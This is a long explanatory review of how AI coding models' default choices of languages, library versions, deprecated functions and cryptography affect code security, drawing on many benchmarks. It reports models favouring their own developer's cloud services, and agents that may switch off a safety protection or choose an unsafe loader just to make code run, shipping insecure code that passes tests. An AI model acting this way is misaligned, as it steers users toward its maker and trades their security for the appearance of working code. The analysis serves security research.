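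Real applications also depend on frameworks, large libraries that provide a program's basic structure. Gu and colleagues used commercial coding tools, running Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks. They named the combination, pasted in any error messages, and otherwise didn't help. With established frameworks, such as Django for Python or Spring Boot for Java, the tools usually succeeded in one to three attempts. With a combination built on Actix Web, a Rust framework, they often needed more than five or failed entirely. But they also had trouble with a combination that used FastAPI, a Python framework, so the obstacle may have been the particular frameworks more than the language. This matters for adoption because the programmers in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey ranked libraries as the main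 influence on their choice of language.

People who work on these tools disagree about how they will affect the choice of language. In an interview quoted by InfoQ (2026), Idan Gazit, who heads the GitHub research team behind the Copilot assistant, described a new question for developers: "How much lift will the model give me if I choose this language?" Developers who ask this will favour the languages that models write best. By contrast, GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that the penalty for choosing powerful but complex languages disappears once AI handles the tedious parts. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, the Multi-LCB results make it plausible for Rust, because a programmer avoids much of Rust's difficulty if a model writes it as well as Python. The results in the Matthew-effect study count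 against the argument for Erlang.

### Where the preference for Python comes from

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python in the corpus fully explains why models choose it so often. They reason that Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should produce a more balanced mixture than 90% to 97% Python. They suspect that model developers give Python extra weight in the corpus or encourage it in post-training. The temperature setting doesn't fully explain the preference either, because the commercial models ran at a temperature of 1, which doesn't change the probabilities.

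However, the comparison with GitHub as a whole may exaggerate the gap. Most of the tasks were short exercises, and Python is probably much more common among those than among, say, operating systems. Because the leading model developers do not publish their training data, outsiders cannot determine Python's share of comparable examples or calculate the amplification exponent from these results.

*Measuring the Impact of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) provides the most direct evidence that a language's share of the training data matters. Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues trained models on code in 14 languages, once in the natural proportions and once with the proportions evened out. Balancing the languages raised the pass rate by about 66% in those with little data and lowered it by about 13% in those with plenty. These are relative changes, so a 10% pass rate in a language with little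 data would rise to about 17%. The models were small by today's standards, and the experiment tested only how well they wrote each language, not whether a model trained on more Rust would choose Rust more often without being asked.

Companies that want their models to score well on coding tests have another reason to concentrate on Python. Several standard tests, including HumanEval, MBPP and the original LiveCodeBench, use only Python, and *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* calls it the language that researchers use most for such tests.

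Ivanova and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, an Nvidia model with extra training in reasoning, solved 64.4% of their problems in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model of the same size that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust, nearly nine times Nemotron's Rust score. The two models differ in other ways, but a shortage of Rust in the pretraining corpus seems unlikely to account for Nemotron's steep drop in Rust. Narrow post-training is a more likely explanation, and Ivanova and colleagues describe the general pattern as overfitting to Python.

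Post-training can be limited to a few languages because developers who reward working code must set up a system for running code in each language. *CWM* (2025) describes a research model from Meta that learned partly by solving competitive-programming problems as an agent, with rewards based on whether its solutions worked. That training environment supported only Python and C++. Competitors use both languages heavily, so the choice makes sense, but it gave the model extra practice in C++, which is memory-unsafe, and none in Rust, Go or Java.

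The differences between models in ProgramBench also suggest that developers' decisions matter a great deal. The odds of choosing Python are about 23 times as high for GPT 5.4 (79% Python) as for Opus 4.7 (14%). Under the post-training formula from the first section, a reward difference of about 3.1β would be enough to produce that gap, which is only about 1.5 times the 2β in the database query example. So two models could in principle start with the same corpus and the same odds and end up this far apart after post-training. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the companies' corpora surely differ too.

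A model's defaults can also lean toward its developer's own products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) devised 20 tasks that need an outside service, such as file storage, translation or messaging, for which several cloud companies sell comparable products. They tested ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to any of the services, acted as controls. The researchers measured how often each of the ten chose its own company's service, then subtracted how often the controls chose that service. The controls should also favour services that are popular in public code, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of popularity.

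In single answers, six of the ten models favoured their own company by a statistically significant margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 percentage points. The margins grew when models worked as agents and wrote ten-file projects, and all seven models in that test favoured their own company. Gemini 2.5 Flash's margin rose to 39.2 points, and that of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 12.2 to 30.8.

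Early choices also carried over into files that had no technical need to follow them. In one project, the first file sends messages between programs and a later one translates text, so the two could easily use different companies' services. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in the later, unrelated files. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba for the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, the company accounted for 77.8% of its choices in later files.

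Such consistency might come from planning the whole project in advance, or from a bias toward the same company's services in every task. Catal and colleagues tested both possibilities. In one experiment, they withheld the later tasks until the model had written the first file, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5%. Advance planning therefore explains some, but not most, of the effect. In another, they fixed the provider for the first file, and the later files mostly used that provider even when it was a competitor, though more often when it was the model's own.

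These results don't show why the models behaved this way. Google's models may have seen more of Google's documentation in pretraining or more examples using its products in post-training. All 20 tasks were in Python, so the results provide no direct evidence about language choice. They do show path dependence within a single project, where the first file influences later ones. A choice of language probably lasts at least as long, because mixing languages in one program takes more work than mixing cloud services.

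### Popular languages and memory-unsafe languages

Popular languages include both memory-safe and memory-unsafe ones, so a preference for popular languages doesn't necessarily weaken memory safety. In the index that Gu and colleagues used, Python came first, C++ second, C third, Java fourth and JavaScript sixth. Of these, only C and C++ are memory-unsafe. Erlang and Racket, which models handle worst, are both memory-safe. If an Erlang programmer switches to Python or Java because models support Erlang poorly, memory safety doesn't suffer, though the variety of languages in use shrinks and the programmer may give up a better tool for the job.

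The harm from choosing a popular language depends on which language it replaces. Using Python instead of C++ makes code slower but reduces memory errors, while using C instead of Rust is the harmful case. The abstract of Twist and colleagues' paper obscures this by warning that Python "may bring more security and efficiency risks" in the study's high-performance projects. The efficiency concern is fair, but the main alternatives were C, C++ and Rust, and moving from Python to C or C++ would add the risk of buffer overflows. The abstract of the version in the conference proceedings, *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, says only that Python is not the optimal language for these projects.

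Python programs can include memory-unsafe code, because NumPy and many other fast Python libraries rely on C. Models' frequent use of NumPy therefore brings some C into programs that might not need it. But this C is less of a worry than C that a model has just written for one project, because thousands of programs share it and many people examine it.

The case for concern is strongest in systems software, which includes operating systems, device drivers and other programs that work close to the hardware. Python is often too slow or uses too much memory for this work, so a model needs another language. Twist and colleagues asked eight models for a "system-level application". Three chose Python most often, and the other five mostly wrote C or C++, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet split its responses evenly between C and Python. About half of the 800 responses used C or C++, and none used Rust, which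 was designed for this kind of work. When these models moved away from Python on this request, they moved to memory-unsafe languages. The request was vague, though, and a single prompt can't represent all of systems programming.

The ProgramBench results for newer models are more encouraging. Models wrote 87% of the rebuilt programs in Python, Rust, Go or shell script, which are all memory-safe by default, though shell scripts are prone to command injection. Even when the original was in C or C++, they used another language more than half the time. But the benchmark consists mostly of command-line tools, many of which can tolerate a slower language. It has no device drivers or operating-system kernels, for which there are fewer alternatives to C.

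None of these studies covers embedded software, the code inside devices such as pumps, cars and routers. Makers of small processors have traditionally supplied tools and sample code in C, so models have many C examples to follow and programmers have practical reasons to accept C code. One would therefore expect popularity to favour a memory-unsafe language here, but there is little evidence on whether it does. A useful study would ask current models for firmware and drivers without specifying a language, and count how often they answer in C when Rust would also run on the device.

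In existing projects, the model rarely chooses the language, so its competence matters more than its preference. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that a large fraction of security-critical infrastructure is in C and C++, and an agent that fixes a bug in such a program will normally use the same language. The agents in LoLBench passed nearly half of the tests for C and C++ projects, which makes it easier for owners to keep extending old code in its original language. The same agents passed almost as many tests in Rust projects, so they can also help write new components in Rust. Which effect is larger depends on what owners ask for, which none of these experiments measured.

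## Outdated interfaces, library versions and cryptography

Flask had an eight-year head start on FastAPI in public code, which may be one reason models prefer it. A library's older functions have the same advantage over their replacements. Public code contains years of examples of the old function and few of the new one, and programmers rarely go back to change code that works. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls. A model's training data also contains no examples of functions introduced after its cut-off, the date at which the corpus ends.

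Suppose programmers write 1,000 calls to a function every year for eight years, then all switch to its replacement on the day it comes out. Two years later, 80% of the examples still use the old function, and a model with an amplification exponent of 2 would use it about 94% of the time. The replacement takes eight years to have as many examples as the old function. If the total number of calls doubles every two years, this takes two years instead, but only if everyone switches at once.

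PyYAML, a Python library, changed one of its functions for security reasons. It reads YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings, and for years the usual call was:

```python
settings = yaml.load(file)
```

A YAML file can contain instructions to create Python objects and, through them, run commands on the computer. Anyone who could supply a file that a program read with PyYAML's `yaml.load(f)` could therefore take over the program. In 2019 the maintainers restricted what this call would create and made it print a warning. Since version 6.0, released in 2021, the call has failed with an error unless the programmer names a "loader", which determines what the file may create.

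A model's training data contains the old call, `yaml.load(file)`, newer calls that name a loader, and `yaml.safe_load(file)`, a safe alternative that existed long before PyYAML required a loader. If the model writes the old call in a project with an early version of PyYAML, the program runs and the vulnerability remains. With version 6.0, the program stops with a missing-loader error. An agent might then add `Loader=yaml.SafeLoader`, which is safe, or `Loader=yaml.Loader`, which accepts the same dangerous files as before. A test with an ordinary settings file passes with either loader.

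### How often models used deprecated functions

Wang and colleagues made the best-known early measurement. They matched 145 deprecated functions in eight Python libraries with their replacements, then found 9,022 pieces of public code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the function call and asked seven models, from the small CodeGen-350M to GPT-3.5, to write the next line.

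Most answers used neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. Of those that used either, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, depending on the model. The surrounding code made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the original code had used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when the original code had used the replacement. Older code tends to have distinctive variable names and companion functions, which make the deprecated call more likely.

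The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mixture of prompts, about two-thirds of which came from up-to-date code. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%. Neither number measures the model's default behavior, since the prompt always contained code that favored either the outdated or the up-to-date usage. The effect of context is more relevant to lock-in, because it means a model adding to an old program will usually continue in the old style.

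Rates also varied by library, from about 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn to 50–70% for PyTorch. In 2021 PyTorch's maintainers moved several functions to a new location without changing how they work. For example, `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The code around the two calls looks much the same, so it does little to help a model choose between them.

The researchers tried two fixes, both of which need a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. The first swaps the deprecated name for the new one in the model's answer and has the model rewrite the rest of the line. It produced a call to the replacement in 85% to nearly 100% of cases, but it requires control over how the model generates text, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-3.5. The second adds a comment telling the model to use the replacement, and its success rate ranged from 26% for the smallest model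 to 97% for GPT-3.5. The models had more trouble using the replacement correctly. Even with the first fix, only 31% to 48% of the new lines exactly matched the original code, although some of the others may also have worked. The researchers tested the fixes only in up-to-date code, where the context already favoured the replacement.

### Old functions and unsafe functions

Many deprecations, including that of `torch.lstsq`, have nothing to do with security. Wang and colleagues did not count the unsafe functions separately, so their results don't show what share of the deprecated calls were unsafe.

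Some unsafe functions are not deprecated. C programmers can still call `strcpy`, which caused the buffer overflow in the first section, and many compilers accept it without a warning. Maintainers can also make a common call safer without replacing it. PyTorch's `torch.load`, which reads saved models, used to run any code hidden in the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has refused such files by default. A model that learned `torch.load(path)` from old code now writes safer code without retraining, as long as the project uses a recent PyTorch. However, the error message for a refused file mentions a setting that turns the protection off, and an agent trying to get the program working might use it.

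Tests that run the code can miss deprecated functions, since many of them still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores the same answers twice, once counting deprecated functions as correct and once as wrong. The best of the specially adapted models scored about 32% on the lenient measure and 27% on the strict one. About 5% of its answers therefore failed the strict measure only because they used deprecated functions, while most of its failures had other causes.

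### Newer models, with and without documentation

Newer models know a great deal about library versions, but they do worse on functions that have changed. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. The models had to fill in missing calls, identify functions from descriptions and recall the inputs that a function accepts in a given version. These are the average scores, out of 100, of the best model from each family and GPT-5.5:

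| Model | Functions that stayed the same | Functions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

For functions that changed, scores were lowest in the most recent releases. Telling a model which version to use did not improve its accuracy. Describing what the function should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but this only helps the model find the function and gives it no information about what has changed.

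When the models named the wrong function, they most often chose a real one from the requested version. Otherwise, they usually named one that has never existed in any version. They very rarely named a function that exists only in other versions, because when uncertain they tended to use common functions that most versions share. Cipollone and colleagues point out that such code often runs, so an agent gets no sign that it should consult the documentation.

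*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much documentation and error messages help models solve 328 problems. Each problem required a particular version of a Python library, and hidden tests checked the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems that four models solved in three separate conditions: without help, with documentation retrieved by a search system, and with a second attempt after a failed test.

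| Model | No help | Retrieved documentation | Second attempt after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with documentation, at 59.4%. The search system found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might have helped more. Feedback from failed tests helped all four models more than documentation did. This feedback can help models fix outdated calls that cause errors, but not unsafe calls that pass the tests.

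A model depends entirely on outside information for changes made after its cut-off. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 2023 cut-offs on 270 later changes to Python libraries. For the 45 deprecated functions, 59% of answers used the recommended replacement when the model had only a short note about the change. The figure rose to 95% with full documentation, and to 99% when the prompt also told the model to reason first and check its work. Documentation can therefore overcome a preference for the old function almost completely, even in fairly weak models. However, models had more trouble getting the details right. Across all 270 changes, only 66% of the answers that adopted the change ran successfully with full documentation, up from 43% with the note alone.

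The form of the documentation also matters. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) reports that models sometimes did worse with retrieved material than with the same information supplied directly, even when the search had found the right function. Examples helped most with new functions. The list of inputs was especially important for changed functions, because an example may not include the part that changed.

Agents can look up documentation, but often they don't. *Update from Hell* (2026) gave agents 203 library-upgrade tasks. GPT-5.5 consulted documentation or release notes in 97 tasks when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, but in only 18 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, so the tool evidently has a large influence on what the model reads. GPT-5.5 more often examined the installed library itself, in 172 tasks with Codex and 151 with Copilot CLI. Doing so reveals which functions exist and what inputs they take, but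 not necessarily that one of them is unsafe.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents mostly opened instruction files they had been told to follow and notes they had written themselves, not reference documentation. A rule such as "always use `yaml.safe_load`" may therefore be more effective in a project's instruction file than in the library's manual.

### Library versions with known vulnerabilities

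A model can write code that calls a library correctly and still specify an unsafe version of it. Programmers often "pin" a version, which means naming the exact release to install so that the program behaves the same everywhere. If that release has a vulnerability, the program keeps the vulnerable code until someone changes the pinned version.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and asked them to give a version number for each library. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one library version had a publicly known vulnerability.

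The versions were old even relative to the models' training cut-offs. The median version had come out 9 to 31 months before the model's cut-off. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cut-off of the ten, January 2026, but also the longest lag, with a median version from June 2023, so more recent training data doesn't guarantee more recent choices. The models' choices were also strikingly similar. For `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. That concentration looks like amplification, but the researchers did not compare the 75% figure with the version's share of the corpus.

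Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training cut-off. The models could have learned about them, but a popular version number probably appears in far more project files than in security warnings.

These results probably overstate the danger from old version numbers. When a model gave no version for a library, the researchers assumed it used the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known vulnerabilities. The most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, came out after the training cut-offs of nine of the ten models, so most of its 400 appearances must come from this assumption. In a second test, the researchers asked for a separate list of required libraries. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of them, but 28% of tasks still had at least one vulnerable library, compared with 46% when the model wrote version numbers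 beside the libraries. GPT-5.4's choice of old versions may therefore account for only about 18 of the 46 percentage points.

Many of the old versions would also never reach users, because they fail to install on a recent version of Python or don't work with the generated code. Only 8% to 26% of tasks had a vulnerable version and passed the installation and compatibility checks. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises the rates. A program may also never use the vulnerable part of a library. The researchers didn't measure what human programmers would have chosen, but people often use vulnerable versions too. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) cites a finding that 37% of websites relied on at least one JavaScript library version with known vulnerabilities.

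Wang, Wu and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and the other was a list of the safest available versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable library:

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given a list of safe versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
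| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |

The instruction made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. The list worked much better because it supplied information the models lacked. Some vulnerabilities remained, partly because about 9% of the libraries had no known safe release and partly because the models added libraries that were not on the list. Adding documentation for the chosen versions made little difference to security.

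### Cryptography

Cryptography is hard for models because an algorithm can become unsafe while programs that use it keep working. The hash function MD5, for example, turns a file into a short fingerprint. In 2004 researchers produced two different inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint, and in 2017 others did the same for its successor, SHA-1. An attacker who can do this may be able to replace a harmless file with a harmful one without changing the fingerprint. Python still offers both functions, with no deprecation warning, because they remain useful for detecting accidental damage to a file. A model therefore has many legitimate examples of MD5 to learn from, and has to recognise when the purpose is security.

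Cipher modes present a similar problem. A cipher such as AES encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, and the mode determines how it handles a message of many blocks. The oldest and simplest mode, ECB, turns identical blocks into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the message stay visible. In Java, the short call `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` normally selects ECB, and a programmer or model has to write a longer call to get a safer mode.

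A limited literature search found no study that counts which cryptographic algorithms models choose when the prompt doesn't name one. General security tests include weak cryptography as a category, but a pass rate doesn't show which algorithms the models used. Specialised studies mostly examine how well models implement cryptography. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) collected 240 programs from three models, but each prompt specified one of two modern algorithms. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that encouraged insecure code, gave no guidance or asked for security. Asking for security reduced some flaws but did not reliably eliminate them. One such flaw is reusing a starting value that should differ for every message, which can make even a modern algorithm unsafe.

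The lack of data on defaults matters more now that much of the world's cryptography needs replacing. Websites, messaging services and software updates rely on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on secret keys and verify signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break both. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first replacements, called post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Public code contains decades of RSA examples but only a few years of examples for the new standards. Some of the newer examples are already out of date because they use Kyber, the earlier design that ML-KEM is based on, and the two are incompatible. Even a model that avoids RSA could therefore write Kyber code that doesn't work with ML-KEM.

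The move to post-quantum cryptography became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced a discovery that each had made independently during tests of unreleased models. Some of the cryptography now in use online has mathematical flaws, which careful programming does not remove. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The migration of their own systems had been several years away, and both companies brought it forward to the first half of 2027.

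Some common cryptographic code is therefore weaker than its developers believed, but outsiders cannot yet tell which. The problem seems to lie in algorithms for key agreement or signatures, since the recommended remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace those algorithms. Models trained before the announcement have no training data about it. If they tend to reproduce common code, they will continue to write RSA and elliptic-curve code unless a prompt, a project's instructions or further training directs them to use other algorithms. Each new program that uses RSA or elliptic curves adds to the work of migration, for which governments had already set deadlines.

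But most programs don't choose these algorithms directly. A Python program that opens a secure web connection usually leaves the choice to a shared library such as OpenSSL. Since version 3.5, released in April 2025, OpenSSL has by default offered a key agreement method that includes ML-KEM. Code from 2015 can therefore use post-quantum key agreement unchanged when both ends of the connection support it. This requires a recent version of the library, so code that specifies an outdated one can prevent it. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a model that pinned version 41.0.3 of the Python library `cryptography`, which had seven known vulnerabilities. The prebuilt packages for that version also include a copy of OpenSSL from 2023, which doesn't support ML-KEM.

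## How often default code is vulnerable

Researchers can test how often default code is vulnerable by asking a model for ordinary code without mentioning security, then checking the code for flaws. This measures insecurity more directly than looking for deprecated functions or old library versions. Published failure rates range from about 11% to about 80%, and much of the difference comes from which tasks researchers choose and how they grade the answers.

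### Ways of testing generated code

A static analyser reads a program without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns, such as user input that reaches a database command unprotected. It can check thousands of programs with little effort, but it sometimes flags harmless code and misses flaws that match none of its rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of GitHub's Copilot in which the static analyser CodeQL found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18% of programs, while people who read the programs found it in 74%.

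An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For the customer lookup in the first section, the test would enter `' OR '1'='1` as a name and fail any program that returned the whole list. A failure is stronger evidence of a flaw than a matching pattern, because the attack worked. But a program that passes can still have other flaws, since the test includes only the attacks someone thought to write.

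Tests also differ in how much code the model has to write. In CWEval, an academic benchmark, the model writes single functions of about ten lines. In BaxBench, it writes the complete server side of a web application. *MACGen* (2026) explains that BaxBench runs expert-written exploits against the live application. In agent tasks, the model works inside a real project, with other files to read.

The reported rate of vulnerable code also depends on which score is used. The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the code lacks the flaw being tested for. The functional-and-secure rate also requires the code to work. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and 90 of its programs work, 30 of them without the flaw. Of the ten broken programs, eight also lack the flaw because they crash before reaching the dangerous step. The security pass rate is 38% and the functional-and-secure rate is 30%,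 while two-thirds of the working programs are vulnerable. A model that returned only empty functions would have a security pass rate of 100% and a functional-and-secure rate of zero.

### Veracode's series

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested Copilot in 89 programming situations where a well-known weakness was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Researchers still quote that figure, but it comes from a 2021 product and is weak evidence about current models.

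The most widely reported recent figures come from Veracode, an American company that sells security testing. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weakness classes. Each task consists of an unfinished function, which can be completed safely or unsafely, and a comment describing what it should do. The prompts contain no security instructions, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the answers.

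In Veracode's first report, in July 2025, AI-generated code had a security flaw in 45% of tasks, for an average pass rate of 55%, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The pass rate was about the same in spring 2026, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put it at 56% in July. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the series' first meaningful gain, to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

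The best score has hardly changed in a year. Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and one task in 80 is worth 1.25 percentage points. Anthropic's models have improved much more since October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49%.

The average hides very large differences between weakness classes. These are the security pass rates, in percent. The October figures come from Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a programmer's analysis of Veracode's results:

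| Weakness class | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |

So the joined database command from the first section is a mistake that models now usually avoid. Log injection is a less familiar one. Many programs keep a log of events, one per line, and write user input into it. If someone enters the name `maria`, then a line break, then a made-up entry, the log might look like this:

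```text
10:14 login failed: maria
10:15 login succeeded: admin
```

The second event never happened. An attacker can use such entries to mislead whoever investigates a break-in. The programmer can prevent them by removing line breaks from the input.

The differences between languages are smaller, except for Java:

| Language | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 62 | between 57 and 64 |
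| C# | 58 | between 57 and 64 |
| JavaScript | 57 | between 57 and 64 |
| Java | 29 | 31 |

All four are memory-safe languages, so the series provides no evidence about memory errors.

The source of the October gain is unclear. The log injection rate barely changed, and the cross-site scripting rate rose by only three points. Each weakness class has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the four class rates should average to the overall rate. Vonk found that they average 50.4%, and that the four language rates average 52.9%, both well below the headline figure of 62%. Using the class average, the improvement since July is about one point instead of six.

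Vonk also found that 62% matches the average score of the 18 models on Veracode's October leaderboard. The breakdowns may also include older models, but the published post didn't explain why they differ from that average. The July report has the same problem, since general-purpose models averaged 52% and coding models 51%, but the overall average was 56%. Veracode had tested only 11 models in July, so some of the gain may come from a stronger list of models.

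The average also depends heavily on which weaknesses are tested. Log injection makes up a quarter of the tasks, yet it isn't among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Without it, the October class average would be 63% instead of 50%.

Veracode attributes models' poor average results on cross-site scripting and log injection to the difficulty of following user input through a program. Santos de Moura and colleagues' exploit tests support only part of this explanation. Almost every model they tested failed on log injection, including the newest, so that result is not a quirk of Veracode's analyser. But none of the working code from OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was open to cross-site scripting, so a current model can reliably avoid that weakness, at least in short functions.

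### When the code also has to work

Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models each write 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, 380,800 in total, and ran functional tests and an attack on every program. They compared each model with earlier models from the same company, which Veracode's averages don't do. In all seven families, the newest model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did.

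No model family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. In the newest flagships, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over two generations, Gemini's share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, to 66%, so the gap barely changed.

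Some weaknesses became more common in newer models. When a task involved searching a text, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the exact words the user typed. The newest ones wrote code that treated those words as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. This makes the search more capable, but an attacker can submit a pattern that takes the computer a very long time to process.

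Results are much worse when agents work on real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in open-source software. "Vibe coding" means leaving the code to an agent with little supervision. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, completed 11.8% of the requests correctly and securely. Of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure.

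Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report repeated this kind of test with newer models for a study published in July 2026. Checkmarx, which also sells security testing, paid for the study but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Kabanov gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and lacked the flaw that the task tested for.

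Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* describes the same 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers. If that is right, the share of all answers that both work and are secure would be lower, between 20% and 34%. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

Some of the flaws had been public for years. In 2023 the maintainers of Starlette, a Python web framework, fixed a path traversal vulnerability, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Checkmarx reports that an agent reintroduced the vulnerability when it rebuilt the feature in 2026.

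The most thorough test of current agents is LSCBench, a benchmark built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code that had contained each flaw and asked an agent to write a replacement from a description of what the code should do. They did this three times for each vulnerability, removing only the relevant functions, then whole files, then a larger part of the project, which made 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

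Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. For 56% of the tasks, none of the agents produced working and secure code.

One of the failures closely resembles the PyYAML example from the previous section. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports data from YAML files. It read the files with the default settings of the SnakeYAML library, which allowed an uploaded file to create arbitrary Java objects. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe option and passed both sets of tests.

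The share of agents' solutions that were both functional and secure stayed level or rose between the smallest and largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the vulnerable design around it, whereas an agent writing a whole module can choose its own design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) provides more direct evidence for this. In tasks on C and C++ projects, every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. Wang and colleagues had found the same effect with deprecated functions.

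GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend heavily on the test. On CWEval's short functions, the share of its solutions that worked was 13 points higher than the share that were also secure. On LSCBench, the gap was 64 points. The amount of code can't account for most of that difference, because the functional-and-secure rate is about the same on LSCBench's smallest tasks as on its largest. A more likely reason is that LSCBench's vulnerabilities come from real software and were deliberately selected to favour those with complicated fixes.

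LSCBench has its own conflict of interest, because several of its developers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was among the six agents. Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tests and task descriptions. It scored in the middle of the field, so there is no sign that it benefited from these connections.

### Weaknesses and languages

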